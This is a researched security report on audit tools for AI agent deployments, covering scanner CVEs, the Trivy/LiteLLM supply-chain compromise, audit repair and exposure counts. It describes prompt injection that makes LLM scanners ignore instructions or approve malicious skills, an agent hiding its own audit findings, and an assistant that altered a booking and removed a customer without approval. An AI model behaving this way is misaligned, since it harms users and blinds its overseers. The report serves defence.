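Audit tools often read configuration files that contain passwords, connect to servers inside the network and open packages that strangers wrote. A flaw in one of these tools, or a malicious copy of it, can do more damage than the problem the operator was looking for.

### Flaws in the scanners

CVE-2026-84809 is a flaw in AI-Infra-Guard that could make its skill scanner report a package as safe without examining all of it. The developers have written a fix, but public records differ on which release contains it. On 2 December, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84809* (2026) gave 4.5.2 as the fixed version. OSV's *Tencent AI-Infra-Guard skill-scan Analysis Bypass via Excluded Python Bytecode* (2026) lists the later version 4.6.0 as still affected. OSV is probably right, because it cites specific files in the 4.6.0 source code, and Tencent's release notes for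 that version don't mention the fix. OffSeq lists no fixed version for the standalone edition of the skill scanner, and no known attacks.

Operators who use the skill scanner should check that their copy includes the code change that OSV links to. Without that change, a "safe" verdict may cover only part of a package. A network scanner that relied on OffSeq's version number would wrongly report version 4.6.0 as unaffected.

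Cisco's skill-scanner had a flaw in its optional API server, which lets other programs request scans. According to VulDB's *cisco-ai-defense skill-scanner up to 1.0.1 Server API exposure of resource* (2026), anyone who could reach the server could, without logging in, exhaust the machine's memory or upload files to any folder. The server is off by default, and Cisco fixed the flaw in version 1.0.2.

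AI-Infra-Guard's web interface still has no login by default, according to the November update of Cankurt's review. Tencent says in the README that the tool is for internal use and warns against putting it on a public network. In the README's June copy, that warning is in a collapsed section called "More installation options", so someone who follows only the quick-start instructions may miss it.

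A stranger who can open the interface could presumably start scans from that machine and read the results, which list the operator's weaknesses. The service also stores the keys it needs to use language models. Tencent's *AI-Infra-Guard v4.1.1* (2026) records a March fix that stopped the tool from revealing access tokens in scan details. Someone who installs AI-Infra-Guard to check for an open Ollama server could end up with a second open server, so it is worth testing whether port 8088 is reachable from another device.

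### When the scanner's model reads hostile text

A scanner that uses a language model is exposed to prompt injection, because the model has to read the package it is checking. The package might contain text telling the model to ignore its instructions, leave out a finding or end the scan early.

Yang and colleagues at Tencent describe two levels of defence. The model's instructions tell it to treat files and tool replies as data, never to obey commands in them, and to watch for disguised text. The surrounding program limits what the model can do if it is fooled anyway. Text the model reads can't add tasks or end the scan, and the file-reading tool can't open anything outside the folder under inspection, such as the operator's private keys. When inspecting skills, the scanner never runs the skill, gives the model a fixed set of tools, and limits how much the model can read at once. According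 to Tencent's README, the developers hardened the scanning agents against such attacks in May 2026.

The program's limits are more dependable than the instructions because they don't rely on the model's judgement. But they mostly prevent a fooled scanner from doing damage, and an attacker may only need the scanner to approve a malicious skill. Yang and colleagues don't give figures for how often their defences work. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that a package's own text can convince a scanner's model that harmful content is acceptable. Fixed rules don't have this weakness, so their findings are worth reading even when the model dismisses them.

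When AI-Infra-Guard inspects an MCP server's source code, its model can run shell commands, mainly to search for text. Yang and colleagues describe a folder restriction only for the file-reading tool, so it is unclear whether a shell command could read files outside that folder. Running the scanner in a container without access to the operator's own files reduces the risk.

### Scans that start programs or send data away

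Snyk Agent Scan didn't always ask for approval before starting local MCP servers. In *Execute First, Ask Never*, Santilli describes testing version 0.4.3 with a configuration file whose "server" was a command that contacted a test machine. The scanner ran the command without showing it or asking for approval. It hid the output and then reported that it couldn't start the server, so an operator would have had no sign that the command had run.

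Santilli, who used to work at Snyk, reported this in February 2026. In April, Snyk closed the report as an accepted risk, comparing the behaviour to that of its main command-line tool. Santilli objected that people use Agent Scan precisely to decide whether a configuration is safe to run. The next day, Snyk reopened the report and agreed to ask before starting servers, show their output and document the risk.

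Santilli's objection is convincing, although Snyk faced a constraint, because a scanner usually has to start a local server to list the server's tools. Santilli suggests that scanners read only the configuration file by default and start servers only if the operator chooses to. That would miss instructions hidden in tool descriptions, but it would be a safer first step with a stranger's file.

The approval prompt helps only if the operator can judge the command. Many MCP configurations use a short command that downloads and runs a package, and the command reveals little about what the package does. Automated scans have no prompt, because when nobody is there to answer, Snyk requires the option that skips it. A later copy of Snyk's documentation adds that the tool also connects to remote MCP servers using the headers in the configuration. These headers often contain access tokens.

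What leaves the machine also differs between tools.

| Scan | Does it start or contact the server? | What it sends elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Starts local servers and contacts remote ones | Skills, agent applications, tool names and descriptions, to Snyk |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from source code | Mainly reads the code | The code it reads, to the chosen language model |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from a web address | Calls the tools of a running server | Test inputs to the server, and descriptions and replies to the chosen language model |

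The second row includes the word "mainly" because Yang and colleagues' overview of the process shows a "sandboxed deployment" when the scanner reviews its findings. A source-code scan may therefore run code.

Operators of AI-Infra-Guard can keep the text in-house by choosing a model on their own server. Tencent also offers a separate health check for OpenClaw that can look up skills in an online threat database. According to Yang and colleagues, the check sends only the skill's name, its source and the OpenClaw version, not the skill's code or the user's conversations, and the operator can turn the lookups off. A list of skill names could still reveal something about a company's work, but far less than the skills themselves would.

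Some scanners avoid the problem by working locally. PyPI's *SkillScan* describes a tool that gives the same verdict every time and is designed to work offline. But scanners without a language model often miss attacks written in plain English.

### Audit tools as untrusted add-ons

An audit tool may itself be a skill from a public registry. ClawHub's *Security Audit* page describes one for checking an OpenClaw installation's gateway, passwords, channels, tools, network and operating system. ClawHub flagged the skill as suspicious.

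The skill contains instructions but not the shell scripts that do the checking. The agent has to download those from a separate GitHub repository and run them. The instructions don't name a fixed version, so the agent gets whatever the repository contains at the time. The repository's owner could therefore change the scripts without publishing a new version of the skill, and a user might run different code from what a review of the skill on ClawHub covered. Some of the scripts also change settings, although the instructions require the user to confirm each change.

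None of this proves that the skill is malicious. Its checks are standard for a security audit, and its stated policy is to ask before sending the user's IP address to outside services. The "suspicious" label alone is weak evidence, because ClawHub's automated review gave it to more than a third of the skills in Koc and colleagues' collection.

Tencent's own skill for operating AI-Infra-Guard from a chat also received warnings. ClawHub's *AIG Scanner* calls the skill apparently legitimate but notes that it tells the agent to scan any local or private network target without checking for permission. An attacker could therefore use an email to make the agent scan the office network. Socket's *aig-scanner* (2026) rates the skill "legitimate but high-risk", partly because it forwards model tokens and agent configurations to the operator's AI-Infra-Guard server, which has no login by default.

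An operator who wants to audit OpenClaw can start with the built-in command, which runs most of the same checks as the flagged skill and doesn't require another developer's code. If they still want the skill's extra checks, they can download a specific version of the scripts, read them, and run the checks by hand instead of leaving that to the agent.

### How a compromised scanner reached LiteLLM

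In March 2026, attackers used a security scanner to get malicious code into LiteLLM, the proxy that often holds keys for many model providers. The scanner was Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. The attack went as follows:

1. In late February, attackers exploited a mistake in the setup of Trivy's automated build system, according to Aqua Security (2026). The Trivy team then replaced its credentials, but Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* explains that it didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time, so the attackers may have been able to steal the new ones.
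2. On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy and of two add-ons that run it in automated builds.
3. LiteLLM's build system ran a compromised copy of Trivy as part of its own security checks. The copy could read the passwords that LiteLLM used to publish new releases.
4. On 24 March, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

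The last two steps come from LiteLLM's own account, which its founders present as their understanding at the time. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three causes: the build system didn't fix the version of Trivy, all its steps shared one environment, and the publishing passwords were permanently stored there. Trivy only needed to read the code, but this setup also let it read the publishing passwords.

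The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that these versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes, while an alert from NHS Digital gives times three hours apart. LiteLLM's own advice covers a wider window, applying to anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. Some agent frameworks and MCP servers install LiteLLM automatically, so people could also have received the malicious code without choosing the package. LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it used fixed versions of its components.

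Choosing a specific version doesn't always protect users from malware. In one of the two Trivy add-ons, the attackers moved 76 of 77 version tags to their own code, according to Mondoo. A tag is a label that a project can move, so a user who had chosen an old release could still have received the malware. Specifying a commit hash instead avoids this problem, because the hash is a number computed from the code and its history.

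The installation instructions for other audit tools expose operators to the same kind of attack. Snyk's standard command ends in `@latest`, which requests the newest version. Tencent's README recommends an installer that downloads a script from the project's current code and runs it immediately. AI-Infra-Guard's skill scanner treats that pattern as a sign that a skill may be dangerous.

Scanners also helped with the response. Tencent added a rule for the LiteLLM attack on 25 March, the day after the attack. The packages were gone from PyPI by then, but such a rule could still help operators find machines that had installed them.

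### Scanners in attackers' hands

Public scanners can help attackers find targets. AIMap, for example, finds AI servers, scores them and can run attacks on them. In a demonstration that Help Net Security describes, it found nearly 2,000 live AI services in 50 countries, 91% of them without a login. Defenders can use such a list to warn owners, but attackers can use it to target the highest-scoring servers first.

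Bishop Fox's AIMap has modest safeguards. It only reads data while it searches, and users have to turn on the attack modules and confirm each target. Users are responsible for having permission and obeying the law. These steps prevent accidents but can't stop someone who lies about having permission.

The case for publishing scanners is that attackers already have their own. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy server received its first probes within hours, and a single request for a server's front page is enough to recognise Ollama. Keeping AIMap private would barely have slowed the people behind those probes, and it would have left many owners of exposed servers without an easy way to check them. Publishing a scanner's rules also lets other people find mistakes in them, such as the false matches in Julius.

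This argument is much stronger for identifying servers and testing logins than for attack modules. An owner who learns that a server accepts requests without a login knows what to fix, and a successful attack tells them little more. An attack module does save an attacker the work of writing one. Public skill scanners raise a similar problem, since the author of a malicious skill can scan it before publishing. Nobody has measured whether these tools have prevented more attacks than they have helped.

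Yang and colleagues plan to use AI-Infra-Guard to map exposed AI software across the internet. That could improve on current counts, but a published list of addresses would be as useful to attackers as AIMap's.

### Precautions for operators

The following precautions would have prevented or limited most of these problems:

- **Isolate the scan.** Run the scanner in a container or virtual machine that holds a copy of the files to inspect and no real passwords. If it needs a language model, give it a separate key with a low spending limit and cancel the key afterwards.
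- **Fix the version by its hash, and delay routine updates.** The malicious LiteLLM packages were available for less than a day, so a delay of a few days would have avoided them. Security fixes shouldn't wait, but operators should confirm that the new version really contains the fix, because public records can disagree about this, as they do for CVE-2026-84809.
- **Keep the scanner's web interface private.** Make it listen only on 127.0.0.1 and shut it down after the scan. Store the reports as carefully as passwords.
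- **Find out what the scan will start and send.** Read a stranger's MCP configuration before any tool opens it, and refuse commands whose purpose isn't clear.
- **Choose the source before the scanner.** Trail of Bits recommends using curated collections of skills and controlling who can add or update them. Anyone who does this depends less on a scanner's verdict.
- **Scan only systems that you own or have permission to test.** An agent that can start scans should need a person's approval for each target.

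## From a finding to a fix

A first audit can produce far more findings than anyone has time to repair. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that Agent Audit, the code scanner from Zhang and colleagues, produced 680 findings when run on OpenClaw itself. An automated sorting step classed 615 of them (90%) as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives plugins wide privileges. It marked another 31 as confirmed and left 34 for a person to review. OpenClaw's own audit gives operators a much shorter list, but they still have to decide what to repair first and what to leave alone.

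### Which findings come first

OpenClaw's maintainers publish an order of priority for the audit's findings.

| Priority | Findings | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open chats combined with tools | Limit who can message the agent, then restrict its tools or use the sandbox |
| 2 | Network exposure, such as a missing login | Fix immediately |
| 3 | Remote control of the browser | Keep it on a private network and approve each device deliberately |
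| 4 | File permissions | Stop other accounts on the computer from reading settings and credentials |
| 5 | Plugins | Load only those the operator trusts |

The order follows how easily someone could exploit each problem. A stranger can exploit an open chat by sending a message, but weak file permissions help only someone who already has an account or a program on the computer. On a machine that many people log in to, such as a university server, permissions should rank higher.

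This priority order doesn't match the severity labels exactly. A settings file that every account can read is critical but comes fourth, while an unencrypted connection to a remote browser is only a warning but comes third. OpenClaw's exposure runbook tells operators to resolve critical findings first and to accept warnings only if they are intentional and documented. Operators can follow both by using the priority order to choose among the critical findings.

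In July, OpenClaw's *Security* page listed a sixth priority, choosing a modern model that resists injected instructions. The current list leaves it out, but it is still good advice because the models in Shan and colleagues' tests differed widely.

### What the automatic repair changes

The command `openclaw security audit --fix` makes two kinds of change. It switches open group chats to a list of permitted people, and it tightens file permissions so that only the owner's account can read OpenClaw's settings, credentials and stored conversations. According to OpenClaw's documentation, it does not:

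- replace passwords, tokens or API keys
- change where the gateway listens or how it checks logins
- turn off any tools
- remove or rewrite plugins and skills

The repair covers only group chats, so a bot that accepts direct messages from anyone stays open. In July it also restored a setting that removes secrets from logs, but the current documentation no longer lists that change. Operators should therefore check the documentation for the version they run.

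In the earlier example, the gateway listened on the local network without requiring a token, anyone in a WhatsApp group could give the agent orders, and the agent could run any command. The table shows what `--fix` should do about these findings.

| Finding | Before | After `--fix` |
|---|---|---|
| `gateway.bind_no_auth` | Critical | Critical |
| `gateway.control_ui.allowed_origins_required` | Critical | Critical |
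| `tools.exec.security_full_configured` | Critical | Warn |
| `security.exposure.open_channels_with_exec` | Critical | Gone |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_runtime_or_fs` | Critical | Gone |
| `security.exposure.open_groups_with_elevated` | Critical | Gone |
| `security.trust_model.multi_user_heuristic` | Warn | Probably gone |
| `summary.attack_surface` | Info | Info |

All the improvement comes from one changed setting. OpenClaw's catalogue marks 15 of its roughly 120 findings as repairable by `--fix`, and all 15 concern file permissions. It marks the three findings that disappear here as not repairable, so the catalogue doesn't fully show what the command will do.

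The operator still has to add a token and an address for the control page, and decide whether the agent needs to run any command.

The repair may affect the group too. If the operator has already approved some WhatsApp contacts through pairing codes, `--fix` copies them to the list of people who can command the agent in groups. Other members lose access until the operator adds them. If no such list exists, the agent will presumably ignore the whole group.

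### Why the other repairs wait for a person

A program can safely tighten file permissions because OpenClaw runs under the owner's account and can still read its own files. Most other repairs could break something the operator relies on. Setting the gateway back to loopback would cut off the phone in the example, and a new token would lock out every device that has the old one. A program also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice, such as an owner's decision to let the agent run any command.

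A separate command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, does replace one kind of secret, the webhook token, if it is the same as the gateway's token or password. The operator then has to give the new token to every service that sends events to the agent.

Fixing a vulnerability also doesn't undo what happened before the fix. Suppose other accounts on the computer could read the settings file, which contained an API key. After `--fix` tightens the permissions, the finding disappears, but anyone who copied the key can still use it. The operator has to revoke the key through the company that issued it and get a new one, and the next audit's results will be the same whether or not they do.

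The exposure runbook describes a fuller response for a gateway that may have been open to strangers. The operator first sets the gateway to loopback, disables direct messages, blocks commands and stops any public proxy or tunnel. They then replace the gateway's tokens and the credentials of affected services, remove unexpected senders, and review recent logs, tool calls and configuration changes. They restore access only after another deep audit, starting with the narrowest kind that meets their needs.

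### Accepting a known risk

Some findings describe a choice that the operator doesn't intend to change. OpenClaw lets operators suppress these with an entry in the settings. Each entry names one check and can include a reason, as in this example:

```json5
{
  security: { audit: { suppressions: [
    {
      checkId: "hooks.allowed_agent_ids_unrestricted",
      reason: "Only my own scripts call the webhooks",
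    },
  ] } },
}
```

The audit then leaves the finding out of its main list and its totals. The `--json` output still includes it under `suppressedFindings`. While any suppressions exist, the audit adds an informational notice, `security.audit.suppressions.active`, which operators can't suppress.

A suppression can hide a problem that later gets worse. The example's finding, that webhook callers can choose any agent, rises from a warning to critical if the operator opens the gateway to the office network. The suppression entry still matches because it names the check and not the severity. The documented fields don't include an expiry date, so the entry stays until somebody removes it.

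Operators can narrow an entry to findings whose title or details contain certain text, but that text may match more than they intended. OpenClaw's documentation gives an example that accepts a plugin called gbrain by matching the words "Enabled extension plugins: gbrain". If the audit lists all plugins on one line, those words could still match after the operator installs a second plugin, and the entry would hide the new plugin too. The risk is lower for dangerous debugging options because the audit reports each one separately, so an operator can accept one by its details without hiding the rest.

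The agent may be able to add suppressions too. OpenClaw checks such changes only against its ordinary rules for approving commands, which by default let the agent run any command without asking. A hostile email could therefore lead an agent to hide a finding about itself. Operators can detect this by comparing the suppressed findings with a list the agent can't edit.

*Quieting the Static* (2023) found that only a small share of suppressed warnings in Java projects were false positives. Java code checkers are quite different from agent audits, but the result is a reason to read a suppressed finding before assuming it was a false alarm.

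### Aegis4All, a repair guide in plain language

Many OpenClaw users wouldn't know how to carry out the repairs that `--fix` leaves to them. Zheng, Tan and Lin built Aegis4All, a skill for people without technical training, which has three commands:

- `safe check` runs OpenClaw's own audit, adds checks on matters such as billing and backups, and gives a score out of 100.
- `inject rules` adds safety instructions to the files that the agent reads at the start of each session.
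- `show guide` explains the repairs and states which ones the agent can carry out itself.

A critical check is worth 7 points, a high one 4 and a warning 3. A failed check loses all its points and a partial problem loses half. The score is 100 minus the points lost.

In a June 2026 experiment, Zheng and colleagues ran Aegis4All on one Linux and one Windows machine, applied some of its recommendations and scanned again.

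| | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 58 | 62.5 |
| Score after | 76 | 76.5 |
| Listed repairs | Approval of direct-message senders, group lists, logging | A `.gitignore` file, limits on paired devices |
| Declined | Moving the agent to a separate standard user account | The same |

Aegis4All refused to create the separate account because moving the gateway there would have shut down the agent in the middle of the job. It only gave advice on prepaid billing, which involves another company's website, and on updates, which call for the user's judgement. These limits are sensible, but they left the Windows agent running with administrator rights, so an attacker who took over the agent could control the whole computer.

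On Linux, the score rose by 18 points, but the three listed repairs could add at most 17.5 under the published formula, because logging had been only a partial problem. Either the formula or the list of repairs must be incomplete. On Windows, the 14-point gain is possible only if both repairs had the maximum weight of 7. One restricted commands on devices paired with the gateway. The other created a `.gitignore` file, which keeps passwords out of shared code repositories and so does almost nothing for someone who never shares code.

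The higher scores also don't show that attackers would compromise these machines less often. The score measures how far a machine follows Aegis4All's advice, so following the advice raises it even if the advice is useless. Zheng and colleagues didn't attack the machines before and after the repairs or monitor them for real incidents. To show that the repairs reduce compromises, they would need to count the successful attacks on many installations, with and without the repairs.

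The researchers also tested Aegis4All with 10 people who had no technical background, a better test of whether its intended users can follow it. All 10 completed the scan and at least one repair, and their average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six finished all the repairs, and all six were among the seven who said they understood the guides. The other three found the guides confusing. With so few people and no comparison group, the study can't show that Aegis4All works better than ordinary instructions, but it suggests that the explanations were a bigger obstacle than the scan.

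### How a rising score can hide the worst problem

Suppose Aegis4All finds nine failed checks on an installation. One is critical: anyone in a group chat can make the agent run commands. Two are high severity, and six are warnings. The installation loses 7 + (2 × 4) + (6 × 3) = 33 points, so its score is 67.

| What the operator repairs | Score | Can strangers run commands? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67 | Yes |
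| The eight lesser problems | 93 | Yes |
| Only the open group | 74 | No |
| Everything | 100 | No |

Fixing the eight lesser problems adds a total of 26 points, so an operator who wants a high score has a reason to start with them. The machine would then score 93 but still let strangers run commands. Repairing only the dangerous setting would bring the score to 74.

Changing the weights wouldn't fully solve this, because any score that adds up points lets enough small repairs outweigh one large problem. Capping the score would help more, for instance at 50 while any critical finding is unresolved. Until a tool does this, operators should look at the worst remaining finding before the score.

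### Repeating the audit

OpenClaw's maintainers recommend running the audit after any configuration change and before exposing the gateway to a network. The runbook also advises operators to widen access one step at a time and run the audit with `--deep` after each step, so they can tell which change caused a new finding. ClawKeeper, the add-on from Liu and colleagues, can also scan every day, which would help catch changes that the agent or another person made.

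The audit is worth repeating after software updates too. An update can change a default setting or add a check, so a new finding doesn't always mean the installation has become less secure. Operators can look up new identifiers in the catalogue.

Teams that keep their OpenClaw settings in a code repository can run the audit automatically whenever somebody proposes a change. This command uses `jq`, a small program for reading JSON, to fail the build if there are any critical findings:

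```bash
openclaw security audit --json |
  jq -e '[.findings[] | select(.severity=="critical")] | length == 0'
```

This check has two weaknesses. Someone in a hurry could make the build pass by suppressing the finding, so the team should also review changes to the suppressions. And the file permissions it examines are those of the build machine, so the team still needs to audit the real installation.

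Scheduled audits are safer without `--fix`, because the flag could close a group that the operator opened on purpose, and its members would lose access without anyone deciding that they should.

### How quickly operators install fixes

The fix for a known software flaw is usually an update, and many operators of AI software install updates late. n8n released a fix for CVE-2026-21858, the file-reading flaw in its web forms, on 18 November 2025. In January, the internet-scanning organisation Shadowserver still found more than 105,000 vulnerable installations among some 230,000, or about 46%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The estimate later fell to about 59,500. News coverage probably prompted many operators to update, though some servers may have gone offline instead.

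Some operators wait to patch even after attacks begin, as they did with another n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613. According to Intel 471, n8n published its advisory on 19 December 2025, and a botnet was exploiting the flaw by mid-January. SC Media reports that 24,607 installations were still vulnerable on 5 February. In March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Over 14,000 installations were still vulnerable after that, according to Baines in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry*.

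Old versions of Ollama can stay online for much longer. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 open servers in February 2026. Roughly 1,000 of them (8%) still had the 2024 flaw that lets attackers take over the machine. Malware Patrol sampled 4,400 exposed servers and found the latest stable release on only about 7%. The other 93% aren't necessarily vulnerable, since a server one release behind may have every security fix.

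All these figures come from servers that scanners could reach from the internet. Their operators may be less careful than most, so the typical delay could be shorter. Scanners also usually judge whether a server is vulnerable by its version number, so attackers may not be able to exploit every server in these counts.

Developers of AI software also have to update the packages they build on. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found that projects made security updates a median of 11 days after a fixed version came out. But only 9 of the 52 projects had any security-related updates to study, so the median leaves out projects that never updated.

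The software's maker first has to write the fix. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on software flaws, examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The advisories cover software in general, so makers of AI tools may be faster or slower.

Even operators who install security updates promptly can miss a security fix that the maker doesn't label as one. CVE-2026-7482 lets strangers read parts of an Ollama server's memory, which could contain API keys and other users' conversations. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 on 25 February 2026, but *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) points out that it didn't mark the release as a security update. According to Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)*, the researcher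 who found the flaw warned Ollama the next day that this would leave operators exposed, then asked twice for a CVE number without getting a reply. The CVE record appeared on 1 May, which by Indusface's own dates was a little over two months after the fix, though it calls the gap nearly three.

During those nine weeks, a scanner that matched versions to CVEs had no CVE to match. Zheng and colleagues also advise delaying routine updates, but someone who did so could easily have put off version 0.17.1, so the delay should last days, not months.

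## How much protection reaches downstream users

Slow repairs also affect people who don't run the software. An employee may have pasted a contract into the office chatbot, and a customer may have given a shop's agent a home address. Someone who emails the owner of an OpenClaw agent may not know that an agent reads the mail. These downstream users can't run an audit, but they benefit when the operator does, because a login that keeps strangers out of the gateway also protects the contract, the address and the email.

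Audits protect users less from harm that an agent causes without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which includes the country's cyber security agency, described a case from August in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and couldn't reverse the change. Checking the assistant for missing logins or malicious skills would probably have found nothing wrong. Requiring a person to approve each booking change might have prevented the harm.

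### From an audit to a prevented attack

An audit prevents an attack only if the operator runs it, it detects a serious flaw, the operator repairs that flaw in time, and attackers would otherwise have used that flaw. Nobody has measured how often all of this happens, so the percentages in the following table are assumed. The table starts with 1,000 deployments that attackers would break into over the next year if nobody ran an audit.

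| Step | Assumed share | Deployments remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would break in without an audit | – | 1,000 |
| The operator runs an audit | 30% | 300 |
| The audit detects a serious flaw | 60% | 180 |
| The operator repairs it before the attack | 50% | 90 |
| Attackers would have used that flaw and have no other way in | 50% | 45 |

Audits would prevent 45 of the 1,000 break-ins (4.5%). A user who knew that the operator ran audits could expect a larger reduction, 45 out of 300 (15%). If the user also knew that the operator had repaired a serious flaw, the reduction would be 45 out of 90 (50%). Users therefore have good reason to want to know what their operator has done, but they can rarely find out.

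The lowest share in the chain leaves the most room for improvement. If every operator ran the audit and the other shares stayed the same, audits would prevent 150 break-ins, compared with 75 if detection were perfect instead. A safe default, such as Ray's login token, can do better than either change because it skips the first three steps for the flaw it covers.

The second and third shares are clearly below 100% in practice, since scanners miss flaws and operators often patch late. For the last share, there is some evidence that attackers look for weaknesses that audits check. GreyNoise's *Weekly Intel OnePager 030926* (2026) reported 51,801 sessions of scanning for Ollama servers, 38% more than before. It also reported the first scans GreyNoise had seen for the configuration files of AI coding assistants, which AI-Infra-Guard also checks for.

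Most of this activity is still preparation, as in the honeypot studies. ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* describes one campaign in which attackers sent simple questions, such as how many states the United States has, to more than 73 AI endpoints to learn which models were available.

Attackers can also get in through something other than the AI software. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes a cloud server that ran the LiteLLM proxy and ended up mining cryptocurrency. Its port for SSH, a remote login service, was open to the internet, and Darktrace saw many connections that looked like password guessing. The company couldn't confirm that the attackers got in this way. If they did, a check of LiteLLM's settings would not have prevented the break-in, but a general port scan would have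 shown the open port.

### How many OpenClaw gateways are exposed

If audits were protecting many people, one might expect the number of exposed gateways to fall. Several organisations have counted OpenClaw gateways, but their results are hard to compare.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys identified them by the title of OpenClaw's control page. Most required a token, so a stranger could load the page but not use the agent.

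The security company SecurityScorecard published its own count of exposed OpenClaw instances on 9 February, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* reports that a search by page title found 24,034 instances, and a later search by the site's icon found 40,214, of which 23,505 had an active control panel. The company's live counter kept rising, and a news story about the report was already titled *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*.

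Three other totals were counted differently. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* gives a total for nearly two weeks. CyberDesserts (2026), in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not*, searched Censys's data and found 63,070 for 31 March, a figure sometimes attributed to Censys itself. The largest total, and apparently the latest, comes from a public list of exposed gateways that AI Insight Log describes in *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*.

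| Date in 2026 | Source | Method | Instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | Page title | 21,639 |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Total over the period | More than 30,000 |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Site icon | 40,214 |
| 9 February or soon after | SecurityScorecard's live counter | Continuing scans | More than 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | Software fingerprint on four ports | 63,070 |
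| Around April | Public list described by AI Insight Log | Catalogue of instances | 250,586 |

Each method misses or overcounts different gateways. Censys's January search used two earlier names of the project, Moltbot and Clawdbot, so it would have missed any control page that already had the new name in its title. A count over two weeks includes gateways that were never online at the same time. The public list records whether each gateway is active, which suggests its total includes inactive ones. One machine can also run several gateways. SecurityScorecard's 40,214 instances were at only 28,663 IP addresses.

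Decoy servers, known as honeypots, can also inflate the totals. When Censys counted Ollama servers for *Ollama Drama*, it found that over 70% of the hosts in one Amazon network ran 49 or more services, while no host at the German provider Hetzner ran more than 26. It concluded that many of the Amazon hosts were honeypots and excluded every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600 Ollama services. Its article on OpenClaw doesn't mention a similar step.

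The share of gateways with known flaws is uncertain too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the deployments it observed to be vulnerable, and 12,812 of them to be open to attackers running their own code. But the company's own article, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives 35.4%. The lower figure may cover only flaws that let attackers run code, since 12,812 is 32% of 40,214, or many newer installations may have joined the count by then. The patches for three serious flaws were only 11 days old when the report came out, so a high share doesn't necessarily mean that operators would never have updated.

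### Why the trend can't show what audits did

CyberDesserts reports that exposure fell by about 53% between February and 31 March, from 135,000 to 63,070. If the baseline is Censys's January figure instead, exposure nearly tripled. Neither comparison is reliable, because the counts differ in method as well as date. CyberDesserts warns that two search methods used on the same day can give totals that differ by a factor of 1,000.

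Even a consistent count of exposed gateways would not measure the audit command's effect, because the count depends on how many people install OpenClaw as well as how carefully they configure it. Suppose 100,000 people use the software and 20% of them expose it, leaving 20,000 exposed gateways. If the number of users then grew to 500,000 and better habits halved the exposed share to 10%, the total would still rise to 50,000.

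A fall in the number of exposed gateways could also have many causes. Operators may have read news coverage, installed an update, lost interest in the software or moved behind a firewall. In March, the Chinese authorities restricted OpenClaw at state-run enterprises and government agencies, though CyberDesserts notes that the exposed gateways in Chinese data centres are mostly outside that group. None of the counts records who ran an audit, and all of them omit operators who ran one before connecting to the internet and so never exposed a gateway.

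A gateway can also drop out of the count of exposed gateways without becoming safe. Closing port 18789 keeps out strangers from the internet, but the agent keeps the same permissions and can still read a hostile email. Some attacks work on gateways that no internet scan can reach. Techzine describes a flaw that let a malicious link steal the access token of a gateway listening only on the local machine. IBM describes another, called ClawJacked, that let a malicious website get into a local gateway by guessing its password. OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked in late February.

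### Telling operators about exposed servers

No published study appears to compare audited deployments with unaudited ones, or to measure what happens when someone notifies the operators of exposed AI servers. Researchers could randomly assign exposed gateways to three groups whose operators would get no message, a warning, or a warning with instructions for the audit command. A scan a month later would show how many gateways in each group were still exposed. Random assignment matters because people who choose to run an audit are probably more careful to begin with.

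Shadowserver, the non-profit that counted vulnerable n8n installations, already has a system for sending such warnings. It scans the internet every day and sends free reports to more than 10,000 subscribers, including 201 national cyber security teams, according to its *Network Reporting*. The reports cover exposed services such as databases and Docker, but no report type appears to be dedicated to open Ollama servers or OpenClaw gateways.

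Shadowserver can quickly add AI software to its scans. In November, it began scanning daily for 15 AI attack frameworks, which are programs that let AI agents break into systems, according to its *News & Insights* page. On 23 November it found about 4,200 exposed instances, according to a news summary on its *Media Coverage* page. Subscribers can find them in their reports under the label `ai-attack-framework`. A similar label for open model servers would give many network owners a free check without their having to think of it.

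The warning still has to reach the person who can change the setting. Shadowserver reports to network owners, who often don't run the servers on their networks. SentinelLABS found that 32% of exposed Ollama hosts were on the largest cloud platforms and another 32% were on telecom or home networks. In those cases, the cloud company or internet provider has to identify the customer and pass on the warning, and the customer has to understand it.

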